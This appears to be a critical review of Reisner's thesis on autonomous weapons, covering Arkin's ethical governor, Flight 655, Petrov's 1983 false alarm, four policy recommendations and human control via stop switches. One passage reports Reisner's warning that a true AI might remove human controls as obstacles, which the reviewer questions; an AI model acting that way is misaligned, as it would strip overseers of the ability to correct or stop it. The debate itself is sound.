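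Arkin is right not to demand perfection, since no army could send out soldiers if they first had to be free of error. Reisner doesn't expect perfection of drones either. He reports that by early 2016 US forces had lost nearly half of the 269 Predators they had bought, and he still recommends that Austria consider unmanned systems. But there are good reasons to ask for more than a slight improvement on human soldiers. A software fault could recur in every robot that runs the software, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it repeatedly. Tests also cannot cover every situation in an open environment.

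Reisner's better answer, on page 276, is that soldiers may decide wrongly out of fear, stress or conditioning, but the decision remains attributable to them. This makes responsibility the issue rather than error. Even faultless software would not satisfy him, because on page 314 he reserves the decision to kill for human beings however far robots develop.

Another of Reisner's objections to the governor is that a true artificial intelligence would try to optimise itself and might remove human controls as obstacles (p. 279). Yet he had said earlier that the algorithm in a computer always stays the same (p. 234). His warning could apply only to a machine that can change its own rules, and he does not explain how a weapon would acquire that ability.

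### Flight 655 and the false alarm of 1983

Reisner opens the thesis by citing Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, as a warning about dependence on machines. He writes that the ship's Aegis system misclassified the airliner. If he is right, the case shows how a machine can mislead the person who is supposed to control it.

But the Navy's investigators blamed the crew, so on their account the case supports Arkin's point about soldiers more than Reisner's point about machines. Aegis might still have shot down the airliner without the crew's intervention, because a system can have accurate data and still produce the wrong result.

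The aftermath also weakens the argument about responsibility, because it shows that a clear chain of command lets a state hold someone responsible but doesn't make it do so. Everyone knew who had given the order to fire. Reisner himself writes that the captain received a decoration because he and his crew had responded appropriately.

Reisner has a better example of the benefits of human judgement. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that several American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov was not the only safeguard, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a counterattack, but he may have prevented a chain of further mistakes.

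Petrov and the captain of the *Vincennes* each had a screen in front of them and very little time. Petrov distrusted a false warning, while the captain believed in an attack that wasn't happening. Any rule requiring human control would therefore have to cover the person's training and willingness to doubt as well as the order to fire.

Air defence is also an easier task than those fully autonomous weapons would face. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that air-defence systems work in simple and fairly clearly structured surroundings, while autonomous weapons would operate in complex and changing ones. Even a trained crew with a modern radar can mistake an airliner for a fighter, and telling a farmer from an insurgent in a village is likely to be harder, for both people and software.

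### When Reisner expects full autonomy

In 2017 Reisner thought that systems capable of rational judgement were still decades away. He expected them to arrive through many small steps, such as software that lets a drone avoid other aircraft, and thought civilian researchers might develop them before the armed forces did. The first fully autonomous machines might not be weapons. He also reports that some scientists expected these first machines to appear under water, where remote control works badly.

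Reisner expected operators to become mere supervisors in the medium term. Later, he expected fully autonomous systems to handle moderately complex tasks, such as unarmed reconnaissance or armed patrols in a defined and marked area. But under the European Parliament's definition, which he adopts elsewhere, a weapon that can attack only in such an area is automated, not fully autonomous.

Reisner quotes an open letter of July 2015 in which more than a thousand scientists gave a much shorter forecast, that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. Such a machine needs far less intelligence than Reisner had in mind, but his objection to removing the human decision applies to it too, so the scientists' forecast is the relevant one for his argument.

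Some weapons of this general kind already existed. On page 289, Reisner lists the Israeli Harpy, a flying bomb that finds and attacks targets by itself, as partially or fully autonomous, and says that six states owned it, including China. On page 276, he had written that all unmanned weapons in use were only partially autonomous.

### The four recommendations

The first of Reisner's four closing recommendations is that governments and armed forces should prepare the public for the growing use of unmanned systems and be open about their risks. He also wants more research on full autonomy, including by civilian institutions. He argues that Austria could contribute credibly because nobody would suspect it of doing such research for warlike purposes.

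In his second recommendation, Reisner accepts unmanned weapons as long as states don't use them to weaken or evade international law. Article 36 of the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. Reisner would add a permanent, independent body of experts at the United Nations, with its own resources, to follow the development of fully autonomous systems.

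Third, states should define exact ethical limits for these systems and leave decisions over life and death to humans. Fourth, Austria should take unmanned systems into account as it modernises its armed forces, which Reisner supports on the grounds that they protect soldiers and make it possible to observe a target for hours before deciding. Remotely controlled systems do both, so Austria could follow this advice without buying a weapon that selects its own targets.

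The UN discussion had barely begun when Reisner wrote. In May 2014 states, UN bodies, the ICRC and campaign groups met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain types of weapon. The UN office there called the meeting "the very first step". Reisner hoped that public debate would eventually lead to a convention regulating or banning fully autonomous weapons, but he thought the main states developing them were unlikely to accept one at that time. The permanent body he proposed could have advised the negotiators, but it would have had no power to bind those states.

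Reisner closes the thesis with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example of a possible software control. The first law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. No weapon meant for use against people could obey it, so it cannot serve as a rule for safer weapons.

### Regulating what nobody can stop

Reisner asks for regulation, and on page 279 he suggests that people should at least consider stopping work on artificial intelligence before it becomes dangerous. But he also says that human inventiveness cannot be regulated (p. 280) and that nobody can stop the development of military technology (p. 284).

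Most of this contradiction disappears if states regulate the use of weapons and leave general research alone. A treaty is unlikely to stop the development of software that helps drones avoid collisions, which also has civilian uses, but states can still agree not to let a drone choose whom to kill. Reisner similarly says on page 277 that ethics can regulate technologies that nobody can halt, and he compares this to the widespread rejection of human cloning.

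His historical evidence for inevitability is selective. He lists the crossbow, gunpowder, the machine gun, the aircraft and the tank, all of which armies adopted despite early doubts. He leaves out poison gas, although he says at the beginning of the thesis that its use in the First World War led to serious efforts at restraint. However, a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than a ban on gas, because a software change that inspectors could not see from outside could let a drone attack without the pilot's approval it previously needed.

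### A stop switch or a decision

Reisner is less clear about what the human must do. On page 216 he says that a person should stay on the loop, with something like an emergency stop switch, even if a fully autonomous system could apply the law. In his second recommendation he again asks for supervision and the ability to prevent a wrong decision. But on page 278 he says that the machine's independence must end at the use of weapons, and in his third recommendation he says that a person must consider the opponent and decide whether to kill him.

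If a machine attacks while the supervisor with the stop switch is looking at another screen, a person dies without any human decision about him. Such supervision might prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't meet Reisner's own demand for an act of conscience.

The difference also determines which weapons a ban would cover. Koch and Schörnig's *Kampfdrohnen und autonome Waffensysteme aus Sicht der Theorie(n) des gerechten Krieges* quotes the US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which counts weapons under human supervision as autonomous if they can select and attack targets without further human action. A ban using this definition would prohibit some weapons that Reisner accepts on page 216. A ban on weapons with nobody in or on the loop would allow them, and a government could comply by giving one operator a stop switch for a hundred drones.

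Reisner could resolve the conflict with his distinction between defensive and attacking systems. A stop switch might be enough for ship defence, where the target is usually another machine. For an attack on people, his arguments from mercy and dignity require a person to decide beforehand. He never states the rule in this form, and it would still leave hard cases, such as a defensive system that fires at an aircraft with people on board.
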